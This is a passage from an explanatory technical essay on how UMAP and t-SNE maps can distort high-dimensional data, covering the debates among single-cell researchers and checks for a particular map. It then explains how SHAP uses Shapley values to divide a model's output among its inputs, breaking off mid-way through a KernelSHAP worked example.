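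UMAP's weight formula explains why it behaves so similarly to t-SNE. The formula subtracts ρ, the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour, so adding a constant to all the plain distances leaves the weights unchanged. t-SNE's weights are likewise unchanged when a constant is added to the squared distances. A very large constant makes all the points nearly equidistant, so UMAP's formula allows a sharply clustered map of almost unclustered data. This is a short deduction from the formula, not a published theorem, and a run with an approximate neighbour search could differ.

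No one has proved a corresponding bound on outliers for UMAP either. UMAP does have a similar mechanism, because an outlier's full-weight link to its nearest neighbour pulls it towards the rest of the data.

Researchers have proved that t-SNE keeps clusters apart when they are roughly spherical and well separated in the data. In *EmbedOR*, Saidi, Hickok and colleagues (2025) call those conditions quite limited and say they know of no significant theoretical results for UMAP. A February 2026 preprint, *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph*, claims to prove that UMAP performs spectral clustering, a standard way of finding groups in a graph. The equivalence is exact for a Gaussian similarity curve but only approximate for the curve UMAP uses by default. Even if the proof is right, it connects the map only to the nearest-neighbor graph and does not guarantee that groups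 in that graph are well separated in the embedding space.

### Where the map tears

On a PCA map, a small change in a point moves its dot only slightly. It is hard to say whether the same is true of ordinary UMAP and t-SNE maps, because these methods have no formula for placing new points. To get around this, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, freeze all the existing dots, add one new input and find the best place for its dot. Doing this for every possible input defines a map of the whole space, which they call the LOO-map, for "leave one out".

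The method assumes that adding one point hardly moves the others. Liu and colleagues checked this by adding a point and rerunning t-SNE from the previous layout. For datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 points, the overall change was 3% to 7% of the layout's size.

Liu and colleagues drew 500 points from two overlapping Gaussian clusters and moved a new point steadily from the centre of one to the centre of the other. Its dot on the map jumped from one cluster to the other when the point was between 47% and 48% of the way along. Near the midpoint, the loss UMAP minimizes has two local minima, one at each cluster, and a tiny change in the input determines which is lower. Points that belong partly to both groups therefore end up on one side or the other, and the map shows a clean gap where the data overlaps. The researchers call this an overconfidence-inducing discontinuity.

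Liu and colleagues also describe a fracture-inducing discontinuity, which produces small false clusters in arbitrary places. It appears when the perplexity is too low, because the loss then has many local minima where dots get stuck. Increasing the perplexity usually reduces the problem. The demonstrations use t-SNE, but they report similar patterns in related methods. A parametric UMAP map can't be strictly discontinuous, because the usual neural networks are continuous functions, but it can still change very steeply.

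Liu and colleagues propose a perturbation score to detect overconfidence. To compute it, they move one input a fixed distance forwards and backwards along each of the data's three main PCA directions and record the farthest its dot travels. A high score means the point lies near a tear. To detect fractures, they propose a singularity score, which measures how sensitive the dot's position is to a tiny change in its input. Many high singularity scores scattered at random suggest that the perplexity is too low.

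Their test on deep-learning features is the closest to inspecting a model's embeddings. They took 512-dimensional embeddings from ResNet-18, an image classifier, for 2,000 photographs of the kinds it was trained on and 1,000 pictures of textures, which it had not been trained on. t-SNE put some of the textures inside neat clusters of deer, trucks and cars. In the full space, these textures belonged partly to several classes, so the map made them look much more like deer or trucks than they were.

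The perturbation score picked out the misplaced textures with an average AUROC of 0.75, meaning that a randomly chosen texture had a higher score than a randomly chosen photograph about three times in four, compared with one in two by guessing. Two standard methods for detecting unusual data had AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.41. The score is useful for choosing dots to inspect, but it makes too many errors to decide individual cases. Computing it exactly took 35 seconds per point on a laptop, or about two days for 5,000 points, although shortcuts reduced the average to half a second per point. Liu and colleagues add that the score may miss distortions from other causes, such as the starting layout.

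### False mixing and the film reviews

Conversely, the film-review map mixes two classes that a linear probe separates with 77% accuracy. A simplified calculation shows how both results can be correct.

Suppose there are two classes of points in 384 dimensions. Each class is a Gaussian cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The centres are 1.48 apart along one direction and coincide in the other 383. The best linear classifier uses only that one direction and puts its threshold halfway between the centres, 0.74 standard deviations from each. It classifies 77% of points correctly.

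UMAP's neighbour search gives all 384 dimensions equal weight, and the gap between the centres adds only 1.48², or about 2.2, to the average squared distance between points in different classes:

| Pair | Average squared distance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Same class | 768 | about 55 |
| Different classes | 770.2 | about 55 |

Some of that variation comes from points lying at different distances from the centre, which doesn't affect how a given point's neighbours are ranked. For a single typical point, the standard deviation is about 48, still more than twenty times the gap. With 800 points and 30 neighbours each, I estimate that about 52% of a point's neighbours would share its class, against 50% if class made no difference, so UMAP would have almost no basis for separating the classes.

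As the gap between the class centres widens, the classifier's accuracy rises much sooner than the share of neighbours from the same class. With the centres four standard deviations apart, the best linear classifier would be right about 98% of the time, but only about two thirds of a point's neighbours would share its class. The calculation slightly overstates how accurate the tutorial's probe would be at a given gap, because a classifier trained on 800 examples can't find the best direction exactly. Reaching 77% in this simplified model would therefore require a somewhat wider gap, though still one far smaller than the ordinary variation in distances.

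Real embeddings are not isotropic; they vary much more in some directions than in others. Sentiment would affect the graph more if it lay along one of the main directions, but could be even harder to see if film genre or writing style dominated instead. The calculation shows that a probe can work well even when the map is mixed, but it doesn't establish what is happening in the tutorial's data.

A direct diagnosis is possible without drawing a map. van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, propose measuring how well the graph itself matches a set of labels. For each point, their precision is

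$$P_i=\frac{\text{total weight of links to points with the same label}}{\text{total weight of all links}}$$

For two equally common classes, a precision near 0.5 means that the labels were already mixed in the graph, so the drawing stage didn't cause the mixing. High precision with a mixed map would suggest that the drawing stage did. Precision can also be high because each point has few links, so van der Hoorn and colleagues pair it with a measure of whether points with the same label form a connected group. Both measures need labels, so they can only be used to check for groups that someone already has in mind.

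### Checking a particular map

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 papers on the reliability of such maps in *Unveiling High-dimensional Backstage*. They treat some distortion as inevitable and advise choosing a quality measure that suits the question. For example, checking whether neighbours are right requires a different measure from comparing clusters.

The simplest check is neighbour recall, the share of each point's true neighbours that are still its neighbours on the map. If *N*<sub>i</sub> is the set of the *k* nearest points in the full space and *M*<sub>i</sub> is the set of the *k* nearest dots, then

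$$\text{recall}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\frac{|N_i\cap M_i|}{k}$$

For 800 reviews and *k* = 30, a random map would have a recall of about 0.04. Chari and Pachter use a related measure, the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the ratio of shared neighbours to distinct points across both sets. A recall of 0.5 corresponds to a Jaccard distance of 0.67, so the same map can look better or worse depending on the measure. A true neighbour that is now the 31st nearest dot also lowers recall as much as one on the far side of the map.

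Trustworthiness and continuity take the size of each mistake into account. Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours. Let *U*<sub>i</sub> be the points that are among the *k* nearest to point *i* on the map but not in the full space, and let *r*(*i*, *j*) be the rank of *j* among *i*'s neighbours in the full space. Then

$$T(k)=1-\frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_i\sum_{j\in U_i}\bigl(r(i,j)-k\bigr)$$

Continuity penalises lost neighbours. Here *V*<sub>i</sub> is the set of points among the *k* nearest in the full space but not on the map, and *r̂*(*i*, *j*) is the rank of *j* on the map:

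$$C(k)=1-\frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_i\sum_{j\in V_i}\bigl(\hat r(i,j)-k\bigr)$$

The fraction in front keeps both scores between 0 and 1 when *k* is less than half of *n*. With *k* = 30, a false neighbour whose true rank is 31st adds 1 to the sum, while one ranked 700th adds 670. Low trustworthiness means the map has brought unrelated points together, and low continuity means it has separated neighbours. The scale is easy to misread, since a completely random map of 800 points would have a trustworthiness of about 0.51.

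Recall, trustworthiness and continuity depend only on the order of neighbours. The t-SNE impostors have the same neighbour order as the original data, so a map shared by both gets the same scores for each. A map can therefore pass all three checks and still greatly exaggerate the gaps between clusters. Detecting this requires comparing the silhouette score in the full space with the score on the map. The three measures also can't detect the false mixing in the Gaussian illustration, because if a point's true neighbours are half positive and half negative, a map that mixes them is faithful.

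scDEED tests each dot separately. Xia, Lee and Li (2024), in *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings*, designed it for cells, but it works on any set of vectors. For each point, it lists the map distances to its original neighbours, from the nearest in the full space to the farthest. It makes a similar list for its neighbours on the map, again from nearest to farthest. The correlation between the two lists is the point's reliability score. (A figure caption in the paper describes the first list as distances in the original space instead.) By default the lists cover the nearest half of the dataset.

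scDEED sets its cutoffs by shuffling each column of the data independently, which destroys any relationship between points, and recomputing the scores. For embeddings, this means shuffling each dimension across the texts. It labels a dot dubious if its real score is at or below the 5th percentile of the shuffled scores and trustworthy if it is at or above the 95th. The rest get no label.

Xia and colleagues classified 3.1% of the dots on a published UMAP map of 29,297 lung cells as dubious and 50.7% as trustworthy, leaving almost half unclassified. Choosing the settings that gave the fewest dubious dots reduced their share to 2.0%. It also moved one group of cells away from the B cells and next to two other groups, and the gene measurements supported the new position. Changing only the minimum distance, from 0.3 to 0.6, reduced the dubious share from 3.1% to 2.5%, so this setting can affect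 more than the map's appearance.

scDEED labels a dot "trustworthy" if it does better than shuffled data, which is a weak standard. Since the default neighbourhood is half the dataset, scDEED mostly tests the middle range of distances and can overlook errors among the closest neighbours. It may also fail to show where a map has torn. When t-SNE split a rolled-up sheet of points in two, Liu and colleagues found that scDEED marked most of the dots as dubious, while their own perturbation score marked the edges of the split. However, this example suits their method well.

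Repeated runs show which features of a map depend on chance. Maps can rotate or flip from one run to the next, so comparing lists of neighbours is better than comparing coordinates. Van der Hoorn and colleagues ran UMAP twice with its default settings on 19,029 nerve-fibre paths from a brain scan. In one run, a class of fibres appeared as two pieces separated by another class, but the same class stayed whole in the other run. UMAP's graph connected nearly all of that class, so the split came from the drawing stage.

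DynamicViz, another published check, also resamples the data before each run to test whether a pattern depends on a few points. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than disagreement, because UMAP discards density and rescales distances the same way every time, so an exaggerated gap can appear in every run.

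## Are UMAP maps informative or arbitrary?

A map can help someone explore unfamiliar data even if it distorts distances and loses neighbours. The most direct tests of whether UMAP's maps help come from single-cell biology. Researchers there measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of thousands of cells, then draw a UMAP or t-SNE map with one dot per cell. They use the map to look for new cell types, paths along which one type develops into another, and signs that two batches of data match.

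### The elephant

Chari and Pachter argue that these maps do more harm than good. Their best-known evidence is Picasso, a neural network they built to arrange cells in any outline the user chooses, such as an elephant, while preserving the distances between cells about as well as UMAP or t-SNE does.

Chari and Pachter made maps that arrange cells in the shape of an elephant, using three mouse datasets: embryos grown outside the womb, the motor cortex, and neurons from the hypothalamus. They scored each map by how well the distances between cell types, and the spread within each type, correlated with those in the full data. The elephant maps did about as well as UMAP and t-SNE on distances and better than both on spread. Chari and Pachter conclude that the shapes on UMAP and t-SNE maps are arbitrary, and that biologists should treat the maps as rough illustrations of a finished analysis, not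 as tools for doing one.

One of Chari and Pachter's tests suggests that comparing groups on a UMAP map can be misleading. They took two sets of pancreas cells, measured with different techniques, and merged them once with each of two programs. Both programs mixed the sets to a similar extent in the full data, but on the UMAP maps one result looked well mixed and the other looked unmixed.

For a set of mouse embryos, one way of scaling the data made well-mixed cells look more separate on the map than they were, while the other made populations that were completely unmixed in the full data look well mixed.

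### The reply

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, repeated the elephant experiment and got the same scores, but they object to the choice of measures. Both correlations measure how well a map preserves distances, which UMAP and t-SNE aren't designed to do. A plain PCA map scored higher than all the others on both. Picasso's designers built it to preserve distances, which gave it an advantage.

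Lause and colleagues added two measures of whether similar cells end up together: nearest-neighbour accuracy and neighbour recall. Nearest-neighbour accuracy is how often a dot's nearest dots belong to the same cell type. Both measures use the ten nearest neighbours.

| Measure | UMAP and t-SNE | PCA and the elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy | over 90% | under 62% |
| Neighbour recall | over 15%, but under 40% | under 5% |

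UMAP and t-SNE also had silhouette scores at least 0.3 higher. The groups that a clustering program found on their maps matched the cell types much better.

Accuracy can be above 90% while recall is below 40% because most of a dot's neighbours on the map are the right type of cell but not the cells most similar to it. The surrounding dots are therefore usually enough to identify a cell's type, but finding the cells that most resemble it requires searching the full data.

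The two teams' measurements of lost neighbours agree quite well. Across a larger group of datasets, Chari and Pachter compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after mapping, and found an average Jaccard distance above 0.7. If *J* is the Jaccard distance, the recall is

$$\text{recall}=\frac{2(1-J)}{2-J}$$

so a distance of 0.7 means a recall of about 0.46, or 14 of 30 neighbours kept. Both teams therefore found that the maps lose more than half of the true neighbours. Chari and Pachter compare that with a perfect map, while Lause and colleagues compare it with the elephant. Chance is a third possible standard. In a dataset of 5,000 cells, for example, a random map would keep about 0.2% of each cell's ten nearest neighbours, so even a recall of 15% would be 75 times better than chance.

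The elephant shows that a map can match UMAP's distance scores even when its outline is meaningless. It doesn't show that UMAP places its dots arbitrarily, because UMAP keeps similar cells together far better than the elephant does. Lause and colleagues deliberately addressed only the elephant argument, so their reply doesn't refute the results on mixing.

### Where the labels came from

Lause and colleagues acknowledge that all their added measures except recall depend on cell-type labels, which the original researchers had derived by clustering. Chari and Pachter point out that popular software packages use the same nearest-neighbour graph for both clustering and UMAP. Where labels were produced that way, high accuracy partly reflects the shared graph.

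To get around this, Lause and colleagues simulated cells with known classes, using the mouse-embryo data as a model. PCA again had the best distance scores, but only UMAP and t-SNE separated the true classes. This is good evidence that the maps show groups that exist. It is little evidence about whether they also show groups that don't exist, because the simulated data had real classes to find.

Chari and Pachter had run a similar test with less favourable results. They predicted each cell's label from its 50 nearest neighbours, and the predictions were consistently worse on the map than in higher-dimensional versions of the data. One of their datasets avoids the circularity because its labels came from barcodes recording which of 96 drug combinations each stem cell received. Lause and colleagues, by contrast, found that UMAP and t-SNE matched or beat the accuracy of the full gene data. The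 teams used mostly different datasets and different numbers of neighbours, so both results may be right.

The silhouette scores are also ambiguous on their own, because a map can raise them either by removing noise or by exaggerating the gaps between clusters. Lause and colleagues found that cell types scored much higher on the UMAP and t-SNE maps than in the full data. They suggest that high dimensionality distorts distances across thousands of genes too much for them to be worth preserving. But Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE can make weakly separated clusters look strongly separated, which would also raise the score.

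### What the two sides still dispute

Both teams accept that two-dimensional maps distort distances, that nobody should trust them blindly, and that calculations should not use their coordinates. They disagree about whether the maps are useful for exploration. Lause and colleagues recommend using them to form hypotheses, for example about outlying clusters or faulty data, which researchers then check in the full data. Chari and Pachter reply, in effect, that a user can't tell which features of a map are real without first analyzing the full data. Otherwise, the user can easily adjust the settings until the map shows what they expected.

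McInnes, UMAP's lead author, has taken a position close to that of Lause and colleagues. He and Kobak wrote the review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* with 19 others. It compares the maps to microscopes and lists several discoveries made with them, including clusters of retracted papers in a collection of biomedical abstracts. But it says a map "should not be used to support definitive scientific statements about the data", and it advises removing the numbers from the axes because they make distances on the map look measurable.

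The case for exploring data with UMAP maps is convincing as long as people check what they find. A false lead then takes some time to rule out, while people might never have made a real discovery, such as the retracted papers, from a table of statistics.

### Maps of ancestry

A map can do more damage when it is the published result. In 2024, the All of Us project, which collects genetic data from people in the United States, published a UMAP map with distinct clusters that appeared to match racial and ethnic groups. Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, tried the same kind of analysis on a public dataset. He included people from Nigeria, Britain and Spain, along with African Americans and Puerto Ricans, two groups with both West African and European ancestry.

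UMAP put most of the African Americans in one cluster and most of the Puerto Ricans in another. A few people from each group landed in the other group's cluster, so they looked mislabelled. PCA instead spread both groups out between the European and West African samples, with no clear break. African Americans were closer to the West African end on average, as history would suggest. Irizarry argues that UMAP exaggerated the separation between groups whose ancestry varies gradually.

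The 2025 review describes the same problem in maps of 3,450 people from 26 populations. A child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one parent's cluster instead of between the two. *When One Point Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a similar example in which ordinary UMAP places an image of a handwritten digit in only one of the two neighbourhoods it could belong to. The paper proposes splitting such points so that the map shows the ambiguity.

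Irizarry's other example is weaker. He drew 100 random points from a single normal distribution with three correlated variables, and UMAP split them into separate groups that changed from run to run. In *Is UMAP accurate?*, a lecture responding to the post, Oskolkov (2025) questions whether 100 points are enough for such a test. The objection is fair, since McInnes and colleagues themselves warn about datasets with fewer than 500 points. Oskolkov also questioned Irizarry's use of a table of distances as input instead of the three original variables. Irizarry revised the code to specify that the input was a table of distances, and the revised post still reports a false separation.

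Oskolkov defends UMAP by arguing that its clusters are "(mostly) not fake", although the distances between them "(mostly)" are. He says UMAP suits single-cell biology because biologists in that field want to discover cell types. Population geneticists, in his view, usually know the populations already and want to know how closely they are related, which UMAP can't show. He adds that PCA has a weakness too, because its map changes when some populations are sampled more heavily than others.

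Oskolkov's distinction is useful, but it doesn't fully resolve the problem in the ancestry example. Whether two groups are separate clusters depends on the gap between them, which is a distance. If UMAP can put a wide gap between people whose ancestry varies continuously, it misrepresents the clusters too.

This also happens in single-cell biology. Saidi and colleagues mapped 25,000 cells from chimpanzee brain organoids (small lumps of brain tissue grown in a dish) and report that UMAP separated some clusters unnecessarily. On human forebrain cells, t-SNE and especially UMAP broke a continuous path of development into fragments. They were promoting a rival method, which is a reason for some caution. But the 2025 review, co-written by UMAP's lead author, reports that t-SNE and UMAP also hid the continuous development in another organoid dataset.

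### Which tasks suit UMAP?

In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) studied how people use these maps by reviewing 136 papers on visual analytics, a field that builds interactive tools for exploring data. Of these, 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. About 44% of the papers gave no reason for choosing their method.

They then interviewed 12 people who use such maps. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a map that was easy to interpret or looked good, four of them without understanding what the settings do. Three chose UMAP because they thought reviewers might criticise anything less familiar. One said, "My advisor recommended UMAP, and I used it without verification". The sample is too small to support percentages, but these are the habits that Chari and Pachter worry about.

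The team next interviewed eight specialists in mapping methods, who all agreed that misuse persists despite years of published warnings. Five partly blamed the polished software for t-SNE and UMAP, which makes the alternatives seem like too much trouble.

Jeon and colleagues sorted the uses of a map into seven tasks to decide what counts as misuse. They judged t-SNE and UMAP suitable for three tasks, which are finding clusters, outliers and a point's neighbours. They judged both methods unsuitable for the other four, which involve measuring something, and instead recommended PCA or multidimensional scaling (MDS), a method that tries to preserve all the distances between points.

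| Task | Suits UMAP, according to Jeon and colleagues? | Evidence from other work |
|---|---|---|
| Find similar points | Yes | Recall below 40% in Lause and colleagues' tests, but neighbours usually share a type |
| Find outliers | Yes | t-SNE can absorb extreme outliers into clusters |
| Find clusters | Yes | UMAP shows real groups well, but can also split continuous data |
| Compare distances between points | No | Both sides of the elephant dispute agree |
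| Judge how separate known classes are | No | UMAP can exaggerate gaps, and can show too much or too little mixing |
| Compare distances between clusters | No | Oskolkov and the 2025 review agree |
| Compare how dense clusters are | No | UMAP's graph discards density |

The four "no" verdicts hold up well, but the three "yes" verdicts need qualifying. Jeon and colleagues rated each method mainly against the others, using earlier benchmarks and user studies, so "suitable" means better than PCA or MDS, not necessarily reliable. For example, UMAP's recall in Lause and colleagues' tests is several times that of PCA, but it still misses most of the true neighbours.

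The verdict on outliers is the most doubtful, and it rests largely on a user study in which people were better at finding outliers with t-SNE and UMAP than with PCA. Yet Bergam and colleagues showed that t-SNE can hide extreme outliers. The studies may have tested different things. Clear gaps on a map make it easier to decide whether a dot belongs to the cluster beside it, but a point that is far from all the others in the data can still appear inside a cluster on the map. Without a similar test of UMAP, an absence of outliers on its map is weak evidence that the data has none.

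In this scheme, finding clusters is a different task from judging how separate they are, but in practice people do both at once. They recognise a cluster by the empty space around it, which the map can exaggerate. It is safer to treat a visible cluster as a good reason to look for a group in the full data, but the width of the gap doesn't show how distinct that group is.

Jeon and colleagues also say that t-SNE and UMAP show well how much classes mix, even though they exaggerate the distances. Chari and Pachter's merged pancreas cells are a counterexample, because their mixing was similar in the full data but looked very different on two maps.

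The study rates methods without considering their settings, because nearly all the papers failed to report them. By its standard, about half the uses of PCA and MDS were also misuses, so the problem isn't confined to UMAP. Switching to PCA or MDS for measuring tasks, as the study advises, doesn't always help. On Lause and colleagues' maps, PCA preserved distances best but jumbled the cell types together. The distance between two groups should be measured on the original vectors.

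### From cells to model embeddings

UMAP uses the same algorithm whether its input describes cells or sentences, so in both cases it discards density and handles intermediate points poorly. But how much a map preserves depends on the data, and the 90% and 15% figures come from three sets of mouse cells.

The 2025 review tested six mapping methods on text, using 768-dimensional language-model embeddings of 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia. UMAP and t-SNE produced many clusters that matched recognisable topics, such as video games and mathematics. PCA and MDS produced fuzzy clouds with little useful structure. Across this dataset and three biological ones, t-SNE kept the most neighbours, while PCA and MDS preserved overall distances best. The main trade-off in the elephant dispute therefore also appears with language-model embeddings.

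The colours on the Wikipedia map make it look more convincing than it should. The researchers found the coloured groups by running a clustering program on the UMAP map itself, so each colour is bound to occupy its own region. A language model then named the groups. The names make sense, which suggests that paragraphs in a group share a topic, but they don't show how separate the topics are in the 768-dimensional space.

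PCA is a worse alternative to UMAP for these embeddings than for many cell datasets. The first two principal components held 6.6% of the variance in the Wikipedia embeddings, compared with about 49% in each of the review's two cell datasets. Part of that difference arises because the researchers had already reduced the cell data to 50 principal components. Still, a two-dimensional PCA map of the Wikipedia embeddings leaves out more than 93% of the variance, so groups that overlap on it may be well separated in other directions.

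Cells also tend to fall into types, and UMAP shows that kind of structure best. Some of what people look for in embeddings varies by degrees, as ancestry and development do. For example, a film review can be mildly favourable, or it can praise the acting and condemn the plot. A map that sorted such reviews into separate clusters would mislead in the same way as the ancestry map.

Text researchers have an advantage over biologists when testing a map, because their labels often exist independently of any clustering, as the sentiment labels in the film-review tutorial do. Nearest-neighbour accuracy measured with such labels avoids the circularity that weakened Lause and colleagues' evidence.

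Lause and colleagues' argument that the original distances may not be worth preserving is also harder to apply to a sentence-embedding model. The developers of all-minilm trained it to place related texts close together, whereas nobody designed the distances between lists of gene measurements to mean anything. The similarity between two reviews is part of what the model learned, so a map that distorts it loses information about both the model and the reviews.

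## How does SHAP divide a model's output among its inputs?

SHAP starts from a model's output, such as a probe's sentiment score for one film review, and gives each input a share of it. UMAP uses only the embeddings, not the output a model computes from them. SHAP calculates the shares with a rule from game theory that is older than machine learning.

### Shapley's problem

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a payoff for every group they could form. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the example of a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. The problem is how to divide the profit among them. Paying each employee the profit they would generate alone ignores teamwork. Paying each one what the company would lose without them can require more than the total profit, because two people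 can both be indispensable.

Lloyd Shapley published his solution in *A value for n-person games* (1953). He wanted to measure how much taking part in a game is worth to a player. He assumed that players can transfer payoffs to one another and that a list of every group's payoff describes the game adequately.

A player's marginal contribution to a group is the group's payoff with the player minus its payoff without. This depends on who is already there, so Shapley took an average. If *N* is the set of all *n* players and *v*(*S*) is the payoff of group *S*, player *i* receives

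$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

If the players arrive one at a time in a random order, the fraction is the chance that exactly the members of *S* arrive before player *i*. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, accordingly describes the value as a player's expected marginal worth to "a coalition formed at random".

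The usual justification for the formula is that no other rule satisfies these four axioms:

| Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | The shares add up to *v*(*N*) − *v*(∅), the payoff of the full group minus that of the empty one. |
| Symmetry | Two players who would add the same amount to every group of the others receive equal shares. |
| Null player | A player who adds nothing to any group receives nothing. |
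| Linearity | If the payoffs of one game are the sum of the payoffs of two others, so are each player's shares. |

Shapley himself needed only three axioms, because his version of efficiency, which Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* reproduces, also covers null players.

The axioms leave only one rule. Any game is a sum of simple games, each of which has a fixed value, positive or negative, when every member of one group is present, and zero otherwise. In a simple game, players outside the group receive nothing (null player), its members receive equal shares (symmetry), and the shares add up to the fixed value (efficiency). By linearity, each player's share in the original game is the sum of their shares in the simple games.

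### "Not good"

As an illustration, suppose that a sentiment model gives these scores to a text made of two words:

| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| "good" | 0.8 |
| "not" | −0.1 |
| "not" and "good" | −0.6 |

There are two orders in which to add the words, and each word's Shapley value is its average contribution over both:

| Order | Contribution of "good" | Contribution of "not" |
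|---|---|---|
| "good", then "not" | +0.8 | −1.4 |
| "not", then "good" | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Average | +0.15 | −0.75 |

The shares add up to −0.6, as efficiency requires. But the +0.15 for "good" is the average of a gain of 0.8 and a loss of 0.5, and "good" does not add 0.15 in either order. With "not" present, as in the actual phrase, removing "good" would raise the score from −0.6 to −0.1.

Breaking the game into simple games shows how the Shapley value divides the interaction between the words. "Good" scores 0.8 alone and "not" scores −0.1, so without interaction the phrase would score 0.7. It scores −0.6, so the interaction contributes −1.3. The Shapley value assigns half of that, −0.65, to each word, which leaves "good" with 0.8 − 0.65 = 0.15.

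A chart of the two shares can't show that each word's effect depends on the other. A model that added 0.15 for "good" and −0.75 for "not", whatever the other word, would produce the same chart. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call attribution a "forced linearization" of the model, and here the linearization leaves out the interaction between the two words.

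### From players to features

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP. They weren't the first to apply Shapley values to predictions, and they credit several earlier methods. Their main contribution was to show that six existing methods all explain a prediction with a formula of the same form:

$$g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i z_i$$

Each *z*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if feature *i* is present and 0 if it is missing. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only choice of φ that meets three conditions. The values must add up to the model's output, a missing feature must receive 0, and the values must be consistent. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, that feature's value must not fall.

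In SHAP, the players are the model's input features, which can be the words of a text, the pixels of an image or the columns of a table. In the film-review tutorial, the features are the 384 dimensions of an embedding, and the model is the logistic-regression probe.

The analogy fails when a feature is absent, because a company can open without one of its employees but a probe with 384 inputs can't run on 383. One early method retrained the model on every subset of the features, which is slow and explains a family of models instead of the one in use. SHAP keeps the trained model and uses a value function, a rule that defines the output when only some of the features are known.

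### Three value functions

Let *f* be the model and *x* the input to explain. For a set of features *S*, *x*<sub>S</sub> denotes the values of the features in *S*, and S̄ denotes the features outside it.

The fixed-baseline value function replaces each missing feature with its value in one reference input *b*, such as a vector of zeros or of averages:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,\,b_{\bar S})$$

The interventional value function replaces the missing features with their values in each of *m* background examples *z*<sup>(k)</sup>, usually from the training data, and averages the outputs:

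$$v(S)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}f\bigl(x_S,\,z^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

The name refers to an intervention on the numbers that go into the model, not on its internal vectors or on the things those numbers describe. Chen and colleagues prefer the name "marginal". *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that the resulting Shapley values equal the average of the attributions obtained by using each background example in turn as a fixed baseline.

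The conditional value function also averages the model's output, but only over inputs that agree with *x* on the known features:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(z)\mid z_S=x_S\bigr]$$

A small illustration shows the difference. Suppose the model adds two features, the background data contains (0, 0) twice and (1, 1) twice, and the input is (1, 1). When the model knows only that the first feature is 1, its output counts as:

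| Value function | Second feature | *v*({1}) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Interventional | 0 in half the cases, 1 in the other half | 1.5 |
| Conditional | 1, because the two features always agree | 2 |

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional value function, then approximate it by assuming the features are independent, which turns it into the interventional value function. Two charts labelled "SHAP values" can therefore use different value functions, and Sundararajan and Najmi warn that this can change the attributions greatly.

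The conditional version is the hardest to compute. With continuous features, the data almost never contains another input with exactly the same known values, so there is nothing to average. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the conditional distribution is typically unknown and has to be approximated.

The value function also sets the base value, *v*(∅), which is the output when no features are known. With a fixed baseline, this is the model's output for the reference input. With the other two, it is the average output. SHAP values add up to the difference between the actual output and the base value, so they always explain the output relative to that base value.

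In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) apply Shapley values to FinBERT, a language model that classifies financial text. They score its output from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). A sentence about a company reporting strong earnings for this quarter scores about 0.94. Their baseline is a neutral sentence that omits "strong" and replaces "earnings" with "financial statement" and "for this quarter" with "for this year". It scores about −0.04. The Shapley values are 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter", which add up to the difference of 0.98. With a baseline sentence about weak earnings, the Shapley values would describe a different comparison.

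### Computing the values

The direct method evaluates the model for every possible set of features, and *n* features have 2<sup>n</sup> sets. Ten features need 1,024 evaluations, twenty need about a million, and 384 need about 4 × 10<sup>115</sup>, which is far too many to run. The interventional version multiplies the number of evaluations by the number of background examples.

The simplest way to estimate SHAP values is to sample random orders of the features. For each order, the program starts from the baseline and switches the features to their actual values one at a time, recording how much the output changes at each step. With 384 features, each order takes 385 evaluations and gives one estimate for every feature. The program repeats this with new orders and averages each feature's estimates.

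The error falls with the square root of the number of orders sampled. Features that interact strongly need more samples because their contributions vary more from one order to another. In the "not good" example, "good" contributes +0.8 in half the orders and −0.5 in the other half, a standard deviation of 0.65. An average over 100 random orders would typically be off by about 0.065, nearly half of the true value of 0.15.

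KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the problem into a regression. It represents each set of features as a row of ones and zeros, computes *v* for that set, and fits the additive formula *g* to the results by weighted least squares. For *n* features, a set *S* has the weight

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

Very small and very large sets get the most weight. With four features, a set of one or three has a weight of 0.25, and a set of two has a weight of 0.125. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the fitted formula must match the model exactly on both.

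The "not good" example is small enough to solve by hand. The exact match on the full set means that the two values must add up to −0.6. The sets containing a single word have equal weights, so KernelSHAP minimises

$$(0.8-\phi_{\text{good}})^2+(-0.1-\phi_{\text{not}})^2$$

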